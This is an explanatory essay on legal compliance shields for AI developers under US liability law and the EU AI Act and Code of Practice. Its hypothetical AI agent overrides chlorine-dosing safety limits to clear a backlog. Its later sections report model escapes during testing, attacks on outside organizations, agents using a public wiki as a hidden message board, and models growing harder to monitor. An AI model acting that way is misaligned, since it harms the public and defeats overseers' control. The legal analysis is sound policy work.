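# When Filing the Right Documents Counts as Obeying the Law: Compliance Shields for AI Developers

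## What a compliance shield is and how strong it can be

A compliance shield is any rule that gives a company legal protection for following a code or standard or for filing documents. Lawmakers have written such rules for manufacturers, polluters, employers and banks for decades, but those for AI developers are new and still taking shape. In the European Union, a company that provides a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) can sign a voluntary Code of Practice as a way of showing that it meets its legal duties. Several American statutes and bills offer developers something in return for publishing safety documents. The amount of protection varies widely. The weakest shields let a company show its paperwork to a jury, which can ignore it, while the strongest prevent anyone from winning damages from the company. People use "safe harbor" and "liability shield"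 for most of that range, so it is hard to judge how strong a shield is from its label alone.

### Fines, lawsuits and criminal charges

Suppose a company called Northmere sells an AI agent that a town's waterworks uses to control chlorine dosing. One night the agent, under instructions to clear a backlog, overrides a dosing limit, and forty people are hospitalized. Before release, Northmere's testers had run the agent through 200 simulated jobs, and it overrode a safety limit in six of them. They added an instruction forbidding this, ran the jobs again and counted four overrides. Northmere then released the agent. It also published a safety protocol, as the state's AI law (also invented) required, and a report in which it truthfully stated that it had tested for overridden limits and taken steps against them, but left out the numbers.

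Three parties can now take legal action against Northmere. A regulator can seek a fine, paid to the state, for a breach of the state AI law. It must show that Northmere broke a rule, but not that anyone fell ill. Reyes, one of the patients, can sue for compensation. A prosecutor can bring a criminal charge against the company or its managers, but must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. For most serious offenses, the prosecutor must also prove a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness (knowingly running a serious and unjustified risk).

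An answer to one of these accusations can leave the others unanswered. Northmere posted its protocol on its website by the deadline, which answers any charge of late filing. But Reyes's complaint is that Northmere released an agent that, by the company's own figures, overrode safety limits in one job out of fifty. So a clause under which a developer "complies with this Act" will normally settle matters between the developer and the regulator without affecting Reyes's claim. A clause under which the developer "shall not be held liable" for a harm does apply to her claim, though whether it also applies to the prosecutor's may be open to argument.

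Lawmakers can limit or add liability on each legal track separately. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a shield against only tort claims (lawsuits by injured people over civil wrongs) and would leave civil-rights and consumer-protection statutes in force. A bipartisan group of US senators wants to add both civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

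### What an injured person has to prove

Reyes's most likely claim is negligence, meaning carelessness that injures someone. CALI's *Introduction to Negligence*, an open casebook, lists four elements: a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and injury. The judge decides whether Northmere owed her a duty and what standard of care it had to meet. By default, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence*, the standard is what a reasonable and prudent person would do in the same or similar circumstances. A developer's circumstances include its expertise, so *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) expects courts to hold developers to a different standard from everyday users. The jury then decides whether Northmere fell short of its standard by releasing the agent after four overrides in 200.

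Reyes also carries the burden of proof, which has two parts. The burden of production requires her to present enough evidence for a jury to consider; if she cannot, the judge ends the case. Under the burden of persuasion, she loses if the jury remains undecided. In an ordinary civil case, she must show that her account is more likely than not. *Michigan Rule of Evidence 301, I Presume* explains that plaintiffs traditionally carry the burden of proof because whoever files a lawsuit disturbs the natural order of things and should have to justify doing so.

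That allocation is hard on people injured by AI, because the company holds most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, writes in the findings of a model liability bill that developers have functionally exclusive access to the design choices, training data and evaluation results that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. Reyes can demand Northmere's test records only if her lawsuit survives long enough to reach that stage. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would make her case easier by letting some plaintiffs reach the jury without further evidence if a model behaved much as a criminal would or clearly defied legitimate expectations of safety.

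A presumption changes who has to produce evidence. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Article III. Presumptions* defines it as a rebuttable assumption of fact that the law requires the court to make once someone has established another fact. In the stock example, if you prove that you addressed, stamped and posted a letter, the court assumes that it arrived unless the other side offers evidence that it did not. Under the US federal rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces in *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence to the opponent and leaves the burden of persuasion where it was, unless a statute or another rule provides otherwise.

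### Five strengths of protection

The weakest protection treats compliance only as evidence of care, and most American courts apply it where no statute provides for more. Reyes still has to prove everything she had to prove before. Northmere may show the jury its protocol and its 200 simulated jobs, but the jury may still find it careless. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) points out that even voluntary government guidance might affect how courts judge a developer's care. Common industry practice also counts as evidence, but *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) cites a 1932 case about tugboats to argue that courts may require reasonable measures even when common practice falls short of them. Following the industry's usual testing methods would therefore not protect Northmere if those methods were poor.

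Under the California rule in Justia's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se*, breaking the law raises a presumption that a defendant was careless, but obeying it does not prove that the defendant was careful. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American tort law, a violation has this effect only if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim. A missed publication deadline might well fail that test.

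When compliance is only a reason for a lower fine, it helps the developer against the regulator and nobody else. Suppose the regulator proves that Northmere's protocol lacked an item the law required. Northmere then shows that it found the gap in its own audit and promptly reported and corrected it, so the regulator reduces the fine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, with reduced penalties, or under some conditions immunity, for companies that discover violations through systematic audits, disclose them and fix them. The lower fine doesn't weaken Reyes's claim, and the self-report may even strengthen it, since her lawyers may learn from it where to look.

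A rebuttable presumption can give a defendant surprisingly little protection, although it sounds much stronger. Suppose the statute provides that a developer which published and followed a safety protocol is presumed to have taken reasonable care, and Northmere proves that it did both. Under the federal rule, Reyes must then produce evidence of carelessness, but she already had to do that and already had the burden of persuasion, so the presumption adds almost nothing to her burden. Litigating in Florida wouldn't help Northmere much either. The Evidence Code, a lawyer's online guide, explains that some presumptions there shift the burden of proof itself, but Reyes had that burden on this issue from the start.

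To give the presumption much effect, a drafter has to make it harder to rebut. The statute could require Reyes to offer clear and convincing evidence instead of merely showing that a claim is more likely true than not. Or it could limit the facts that count as rebuttal, for instance to proof that Northmere hid a known danger. Reyes's case would then depend entirely on Northmere's missing numbers. Presumptions help a company far more when it would otherwise have to prove its own compliance, as is usual in European product law.

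With an affirmative defense, the company takes on the burden of proof. FindLaw defines it as a defense that does not deny the accusation but gives another reason why the defendant cannot be held liable. If Reyes proves negligence, Northmere may then prove that it published its protocol and followed it. If it succeeds, it wins even though it was careless. USLegal's *Civil Procedure Affirmative Defenses Law and Legal Definition* explains that a defendant must raise the defense in its first formal answer to the lawsuit or lose it, and that the standard of proof may be the ordinary civil one or the higher "clear and convincing" one. Whether the defense succeeds depends largely on what the protocol promised. If Northmere had promised to release no agent that overrides limits in more than one percent of tests, four overrides in 200 tests would defeat the defense. Because it promised only to "test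 and mitigate", it probably qualifies. Companies that expect to need this defense therefore have a reason to promise little.

Immunity bars the claim altogether once the company meets the conditions. Reyes can no longer win by proving carelessness, and a judge may dismiss her suit before she sees any test records. She can still contest the conditions or argue that an exception applies, and the usual exceptions are for intentional or reckless harm. The paperwork that earns Northmere immunity can also help it answer a charge of recklessness. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* observes that adherence to standards and voluntary guides gives developers a defense against a claim of recklessness.

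The scope of an immunity can also produce odd results. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, an Illinois bill better known as SB 3444, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms", which for injuries means death or serious injury to at least 100 people. Northmere could therefore owe damages for seriously injuring 40 patients but, if the rest of the definition were met, owe nothing for seriously injuring 400.

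This ranking is a rough guide to how strongly each protection shields a company that has qualified for it. A presumption that Reyes can rebut only by proving deliberate concealment may protect Northmere better than an affirmative defense that requires Northmere to prove ten conditions.

### What a company must do to earn it

How much a shield's strength matters depends on what a developer must do to earn it. A developer can earn protection in four ways, and Northmere's case shows how they differ.

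Filing a document is the least demanding condition. Anyone can check in a few minutes whether Northmere published a protocol, but publication doesn't show how the agent behaves. Some proposals also set a standard for the document's quality. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill whose text appears on congress.wiki, ties developers' immunity to a public model card (a technical document on a model's data, testing and limits) that is at least as rigorous as those of industry peers. How demanding this standard is depends on how rigorous the peers' cards are.

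A developer has to act to follow a standard. If an industry standard called for at least 200 simulated jobs and a response to every failure found, Northmere met it. Whether that made the waterworks safer depends on whether the standard requires the right tests and is up to date with what agents can now do.

With an outside check, someone other than the company judges whether it qualifies for protection. Under Ball's proposal, private bodies that the government authorizes and oversees would certify developers who opt in and meet a heightened standard of care. A good certifier would ask Northmere why four overrides remained, while a poor one would only confirm that the tests took place. Since developers could choose among certifiers, Ball includes safeguards to keep certifiers from competing by lowering their standards.

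The public wants the risk itself to fall, and Northmere has little evidence that it did. Its overrides fell from six in 200 to four in 200, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Northmere filed its document, met its standard and could have satisfied a lenient auditor, even though its agent was about as dangerous as before.

If the protection depended on reduced risk, a court would have to decide after the accident whether Northmere had done enough, which is nearly what a court already decides in a negligence trial. Such a shield would give Northmere very little certainty. Because Northmere can complete a filing in advance, a shield based on filing gives it nearly complete certainty but gives a court very little information about the danger. Standards and outside checks are attempts at a compromise, a condition that a company can verify beforehand and that still has some connection with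 the harm.

### The case for shields and the case against

Supporters argue that a shield gives developers certainty. "Reasonable care" has no settled meaning for a technology that changes every few months, and a developer may learn what it meant only from a jury, years later. A shield tells the developer in advance what to do, and gives it a reason to accept oversight that no law yet compels. Ball's proposal offers this bargain only for customers' misuse of a model, so an accident like the one at the waterworks would probably fall outside it. Supporters also argue that shields give developers a reason to record their safety work, because testing and disclosure would earn them protection. Without a shield, Northmere's lawyers might reasonably wish that nobody had written down "four in 200", even though records of testing and monitoring are also the best evidence of care. Many organizations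 that deploy AI do not keep such records, according to JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*.

Critics, whose main target has been the Illinois bill, reply that shields reward paperwork and leave victims to bear the loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, called the bill's conditions "a very weak requirement" for near total protection, and Anat Lior of Drexel University objected that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI had testified for the bill, but by May it was telling the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's safe harbor (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to hold AI's creators liable for what they build (Bracken,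 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan put forward a draft proposal that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The complaint about victims does not apply to every shield. A lower fine takes nothing from Reyes, and compliance as evidence leaves her with a fair chance before a jury. Under immunity, she cannot recover from the developer, but someone still has to pay her hospital bills. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025) treats immunity in return for audits and disclosures as one policy tool and no-fault compensation, which pays victims regardless of who was to blame, as another. A legislature could enact both to give the developer certainty and compensate Reyes, but the Illinois bill contains no compensation fund.

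## What signing the EU Code of Practice gives a model provider

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models protects a company far less than the Illinois bill would. Providers that sign it get an accepted way of showing that they comply with the law, a promise of simpler supervision, and perhaps a smaller fine if they break the rules anyway. Contrary to a common claim, the law does not give them a "presumption of conformity", which would require regulators to assume that a provider complies until they can show otherwise.

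The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets binding but brief duties for these models, and the Code fills in the details. According to Gil Gasiola (2025), independent experts and more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society and rightsholders developed the Code. The European Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) lists its three chapters as Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security.

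### What the AI Act says about codes

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

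The mistake about the presumption of conformity probably comes from two neighboring sentences in Article 53(4), which appear in the European Commission's *Article 53*. The first lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) is published. The second grants that presumption to providers that comply with harmonised standards, as far as those standards cover the duty in question, and doesn't mention codes. Article 55(2), in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, draws the same distinction for models with systemic risk.

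Suppose that Northmere, the developer in the waterworks case, also trained the model behind its agent and sells access to that model in the EU, and that the Commission doubts whether Northmere tested the model properly. If Northmere had met a harmonised standard for testing, the Commission would have to assume that the tests satisfied the Act until it could show otherwise. With only the Code to rely on, Northmere could prove that it did what the Code calls for, but the Commission could still decide that Article 55 required more. According to the Code's own list of objectives, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

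Signing the code proves even less on its own. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes signing as a signal that the provider intends to adhere to the code. Northmere would still have to show that it had done so.

Under Article 56, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these providers) and the AI Board (which represents the member states) assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the Board concluded that the Code was an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. They assessed the text of the Code and did not examine whether any signatory followed it. Their assessment was only an opinion, although Article 56, as enacted in 2024, also allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the EU through a formal implementing act.

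Article 101 caps fines at 3 percent of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. In deciding the amount, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and take account of commitments the provider made in a code of practice, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

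This gives a signatory grounds to argue for a lower fine, but the Act does not specify a reduction. If Northmere had a turnover of €2 billion, it would face a fine of up to €60 million. If the Commission had considered €40 million appropriate before looking at Northmere's commitments under the Code, it could then take off €10 million or nothing. The article does not say that commitments must count in the provider's favor, and a provider that promised a safety measure and then skipped it might do better if the Commission ignored the promise. Adherence may help more when the Commission is deciding whether to impose a fine at all, because it can do so only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A provider that followed the Code carefully has a decent argument that it was not negligent.

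The Code therefore works only before the Commission, as evidence of compliance and as a possible reason for a lower fine. These are the two weakest kinds of compliance shield.

### What a signatory has to produce

To sign the Code, a provider fills in a form, has someone with authority to bind the company sign it, and emails it to the AI Office. A provider can opt out of whole chapters, but the European Commission's FAQ on the Code warns that it can't then use the Code to help show compliance on those subjects. A provider whose models pose no systemic risk may still sign the Safety and Security chapter if it names the models it will apply the chapter to.

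The Transparency chapter comes with a Model Documentation Form. Northmere would record the model's architecture and size, how the model is distributed and was trained, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. The form marks each item according to who may see it: companies building on the model, national authorities or the AI Office. The authorities get their items only if they ask. Northmere must keep the form up to date and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on sale, so an investigator can compare what the company recorded at different times.

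Under the Copyright chapter, Northmere would adopt a copyright policy, respect website owners' machine-readable opt-outs when it collects data, and give rightsholders a way to submit complaints. The Code contains no measure for the public summary of training data that Article 53 also requires. The Commission issued a separate template for that summary in July 2025. A provider that signs and follows all three chapters can therefore still break Article 53 by failing to publish the summary.

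Providers of models with systemic risk have the most to do under the Code and must write two further documents. The first, the Safety and Security Framework, describes how the company assesses and manages severe risks across all its models. It must cover at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Northmere would define levels for these risks, state which levels it considers acceptable, and explain what it will do when a model approaches the next level. The Code specifies what kind of criteria Northmere must write but largely leaves it to set the limits. A developer that expects the Commission to judge it by its own Framework has the same reason to promise little as one that expects to defend its safety protocol in an American court.

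The second document is the Model Report, which applies the Framework to a single model. In it, Northmere would describe its tests and their results, the safeguards it added, any outside evaluation, and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. If it treated overridden safety limits as a sign of possible loss of control, the report should include its "four in 200" figure and explain why it released the model anyway. Omitting that figure would be much harder to defend here than in the American safety report from the waterworks example, which could leave it out and still be truthful.

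Northmere would have to give the AI Office its Framework within five business days of adopting it and the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It could deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sent an interim version and was acting in good faith. Providers upload both documents through EU SEND, a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The public would get at most a summary of each document.

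Signatories also promise to report serious incidents by set deadlines. The first report is due two days after the provider learns that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. Article 55 requires only that providers report "without undue delay", so signing gives the Commission a much more exact deadline to hold the provider to.

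### Who signed and what happens to the others

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were all on the Commission's first list of signatories, dated 1 August 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The large Chinese developers were also missing from the list. Companies can sign or withdraw at any time. The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, and will ask signatories to sign again when it updates the Code.

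A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does. It must show by "other adequate means" that it meets them and report its measures to the AI Office through the same platform. The FAQ suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. They will typically also have to supply more detail about later changes to a model.

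Refusing to sign therefore doesn't free Meta from the Code. If it follows the FAQ's advice, it will explain to the AI Office, measure by measure, where it departs from a document it rejected. But by not signing, Meta can more easily argue that the Act requires less than the Code does. A signatory can make that argument too, but it will sound odd from a company that promised to do more. If Kaplan was right that parts of the Code go beyond the Act, signatories have taken on extra commitments in exchange for an easier relationship with the regulator.

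### What the Commission promised signatories

In its FAQ, the Commission's main promise to providers that adhere to the Code is that it will focus its enforcement on monitoring that adherence. The Commission also says these providers enjoy more trust because they are open about their measures. The July 2025 invitation to sign listed "streamlined compliance", greater predictability and less administrative work as benefits.

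Signing the Code is useful to a company whose business is running normally. Its compliance staff have one list of measures to work through, and the AI Office's questions should mostly follow that list. But the Commission kept the power to investigate signatories, evaluate their models and fine them, and a signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines makes the infringement easier to spot.

Under the FAQ, the AI Office would also "not necessarily" treat a signatory as having broken its commitments if it did not carry them all out immediately. The office would assume good faith and help the signatory adhere to the code. The FAQ gave the example of cybersecurity measures, which take time to build. It set no end date for this leniency, but the Commission's power to fine providers took effect on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

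The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how it reads the Act and will guide its enforcement, but they are not legally binding. EU courts have still given some weight to such documents. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about a cartel of pipe makers, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will act. If it then departs from them without good reason, it may breach principles such as equal treatment or the protection of legitimate expectations. A signatory could try that argument if the Commission treated it more harshly than a company that never signed. The argument would be harder to make from a phrase like "increased trust", which commits the Commission to nothing specific, or from an FAQ, which is less formal than the fining guidelines in the pipe case.

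### The first information requests

Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these duties, and under Article 89 the AI Office monitors adherence to approved codes (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers cover any company offering a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered.

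*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the Commission's powers in order. The Commission can demand documents and information, then evaluate a model itself or have others do so. It can order a provider to reduce risks, and finally restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before giving such an order, it normally holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can make those commitments binding, though the promises in the Code stay voluntary.

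The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found supervision very cooperative until then. He reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office assumed companies had used the previous year to check whether the rules covered them, draft their documents and appoint a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. In practice, then, the AI Office measures all providers against the Code, which fits the FAQ's advice on gap analysis.

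Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described the EU's questions to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. Questions about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions.

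Virkkunen also said that some providers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, reports that most of the requests went to firms not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Companies already talking to the regulator therefore seem to have been less likely to receive a request in August. Signatories may be more likely to talk to the regulator, which would be an indirect benefit of signing, but these accounts don't show that the AI Office chose whom to question based on who had signed.

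According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request for information gets a second request and then risks a fine. The Commission can also fine a provider for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer. This makes everything a signatory wrote earlier matter more, because the AI Office can check new answers against the company's Framework and Model Report for contradictions.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

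OpenAI, one of the best-known signatories, disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, another well-known signatory, said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it.

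The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when that report had arrived. Cornelißen points out that the date matters because The Next Web, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode weeks before they confirmed it publicly. That doesn't prove the report was late, since a company can tell the regulator before it tells the public. Regnier told reporters that "incident reports are not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned to take. On 11 September he added that the Commission could, in extreme cases, recall models.

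By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as the first test of the AI Act's rules. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. Constantin relied on the Euronews story for this and had not independently verified it.

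The AI Office reportedly found documents from OpenAI and Anthropic inadequate, which matters to anyone who hopes that documents will satisfy a regulator. This detail is uncertain because it rests on a single news report. The summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) does not identify the documents or say what they lacked. They could have been the Model Reports that the Code requires, or accounts of the incidents that the companies wrote for the public. The finding would say much more about the Code if they were Model Reports, because the AI Office would then have found the Code's central document inadequate in its first serious test.

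In November, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the Act.

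### Does the Act apply to a test that goes wrong?

Both companies may have a defense unrelated to the Code. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, and the models escaped during testing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to developing and testing models, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

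A Commission official, whom Bot Mutiny also quotes from the Euronews story, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase. But the official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The breach affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The wording of the Act favors Scannell's position over the official's. The Act defines placing a model on the market in terms of supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and putting a system into service as supplying it for use or using it oneself for its intended purpose. An agent that escapes against its developer's wishes doesn't fit either definition well. Neither definition includes the official's test of whether the escape affected the EU market. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for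 having a law that covers escapes, but it doesn't show that the Act covers them.

The Commission has other options, though. The Act excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. An agent attacking another company's servers is operating in the real world, although the Act's definition of such testing seems meant for planned trials. Stanciuc also reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

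A developer's internal use of a model can also bring the model under the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and offers that system to others or puts it into service. The rule has an exception for purely internal processes, which does not cover models with systemic risk. The rule would help the Commission only if the company had used the escaped model in such a system. A model that had never left the test environment would still fall outside it.

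The Code makes the Act's research exemption more awkward for signatories than for other providers. In the Safety and Security chapter, signatories recognise that they should assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before it goes on sale. If OpenAI or Anthropic relies on the exemption, it will be arguing that the law never required something it promised to do. The argument may well succeed, since the Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act but not separately for breaking the Code. But the AI Office told signatories that it would monitor their adherence, and it can ask them how they kept that promise.

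### How much the signature has helped

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code but still received detailed questions, and they may still face formal investigations. This is consistent with what the Commission offered signatories. A fair test of the Code's value would compare them with a company that had not signed, such as Meta, after a similar incident. That company might have faced a formal investigation within weeks, or it might have received the same questions on the same dates.

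Signing the Code probably makes routine supervision easier. Its value seems to fall sharply after a serious incident. The Commission trusts signatories because they are open about what they do, and a signatory is not being open if the Commission has to ask how many times its agents have escaped. From then on, the company's position depends mainly on how well its records explain what it knew and why it went ahead. The fine reduction under Article 101 is still untested. If either investigation ends in a fine, the Commission's decision will give the first indication of how much commitments under the Code reduce it.

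Some critics think the Code's documents deserve less trust even in quiet times. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organizations, wrote to EU leaders in November with support from two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. According to Uuk's summary of their complaint, the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and the EU needs to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. Northmere's Model Report could give the right number of overrides and still describe tests that were too easy, which would be hard for an official to notice from the report alone. Some outside testing has begun. By 10 September, according to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was running its own tests on both.

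## How standards and certificates create a presumption in EU product law

The presumption of conformity, which signatories of the Code of Practice do not get, comes from EU product law. Makers of toys, lifts and medical devices whose products meet official standards have relied on it for decades. The AI Act offers the same protection for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run a water supply. Companies can't use most of that protection yet, because nearly all the standards are still drafts.

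### A division of labor from 1985

Until the mid-1980s, European governments tried to agree on detailed technical rules for each type of product, which could take years. In 1985 they adopted the "New Approach". Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that EU legislators now set only the essential requirements, for example that a medical device must not endanger patients. Standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations of national standards organizations, then write the technical specifications. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, products that follow the standard are presumed to meet the essential requirements it covers.

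A manufacturer may prove that its product meets the essential requirements without following the standard, but in practice most follow it. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the product to declare that it complies with EU law. No outsider has to check this declaration for low-risk products, but for riskier ones the manufacturer must first hire a notified body, usually a private company, which a member state has authorized to check products or quality systems before sale.

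The AI Act follows this model. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) points out that the Act, unlike the rules for new medicines, does not have a public authority evaluate and authorize high-risk systems.

### What regulators must presume about a high-risk system

Suppose Northmere sells its chlorine-dosing agent to a European waterworks. The agent would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list includes safety components in water supply. It would then have to meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

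According to *Article 40*, RGPD's reprint of the amended text, the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". If a standard on human oversight called for a working stop button and Northmere's agent had one, regulators would have to presume that the agent met the part of the oversight requirement that the standard covered, but they would not have to presume that the agent was accurate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that each cited standard will have an annex matching its clauses to the Act's requirements, so a company can see which requirements the presumption covers.

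A standard gives no presumption of conformity unless the Official Journal cites it. Northmere might already hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but that certificate would not give it the presumption. The Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions out of line with the Act, and requested a new European standard instead.

According to the FAQ, the presumption puts the burden on public authorities to disprove conformity. For most high-risk systems, those are the member states' market surveillance authorities. They can demand a provider's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. An authority could show that Northmere's agent does not meet the standard, perhaps because the stop button fails under load. It could also show that the agent meets the standard but still violates the Act because the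 standard falls short. Article 79 lists shortcomings in harmonised standards among the possible causes of a violation.

Even full compliance does not guarantee that a product stays on the market. Under Article 82, an authority that finds a compliant system dangerous must still require the company to remove the danger. After forty people went to hospital, the authority could therefore order changes to the agent without first rebutting the presumption of compliance.

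The presumption is still valuable to Northmere because, with a standard, the authority has to find the fault, instead of the company having to demonstrate that its agent complies. The authority may have little evidence besides the company's own documents.

Judges in private disputes are in a different position from regulators. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued a supplier over crushed stone that had damaged a youth center in Dublin. The EU Court of Justice held that the presumption in the construction-products directive did not bind a national court deciding whether the stone was fit for purpose under sales law.

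The Act has other routes to a presumption. If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate work, the European Commission can write "common specifications" itself, under the conditions in *Article 41*. These carry the same presumption but are less voluntary than a standard, since a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. *Article 42* adds narrower presumptions for systems with certain cybersecurity certificates and for systems trained and tested on data that reflects the setting where customers will use them. If Northmere used data from similar waterworks, it would be presumed to satisfy the Act's rule on matching data to the setting, but not the rules about errors or bias in that data.

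Companies can also test a system under official supervision in a "regulatory sandbox". Ahern notes that taking part does not give them a presumption of conformity, which may make sandboxes less attractive than following a standard. However, Article 57 protects participants from fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith.

### When a company may check itself

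The European Commission's *Article 43* determines who checks a high-risk system before sale. For biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces or emotions, the provider may do the check itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must hire an outside assessor, called a notified body, so standards are especially valuable to these providers.

In the other areas on the Act's list, including hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure, providers assess their own systems, even if they don't follow a standard. Northmere, which falls into this group, would examine its own quality system and technical documentation, sign a declaration and apply the CE marking. Nobody outside the company would have to ask why the agent still overrode safety limits in four of 200 simulated jobs. The Commission can extend outside checks to these areas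 later.

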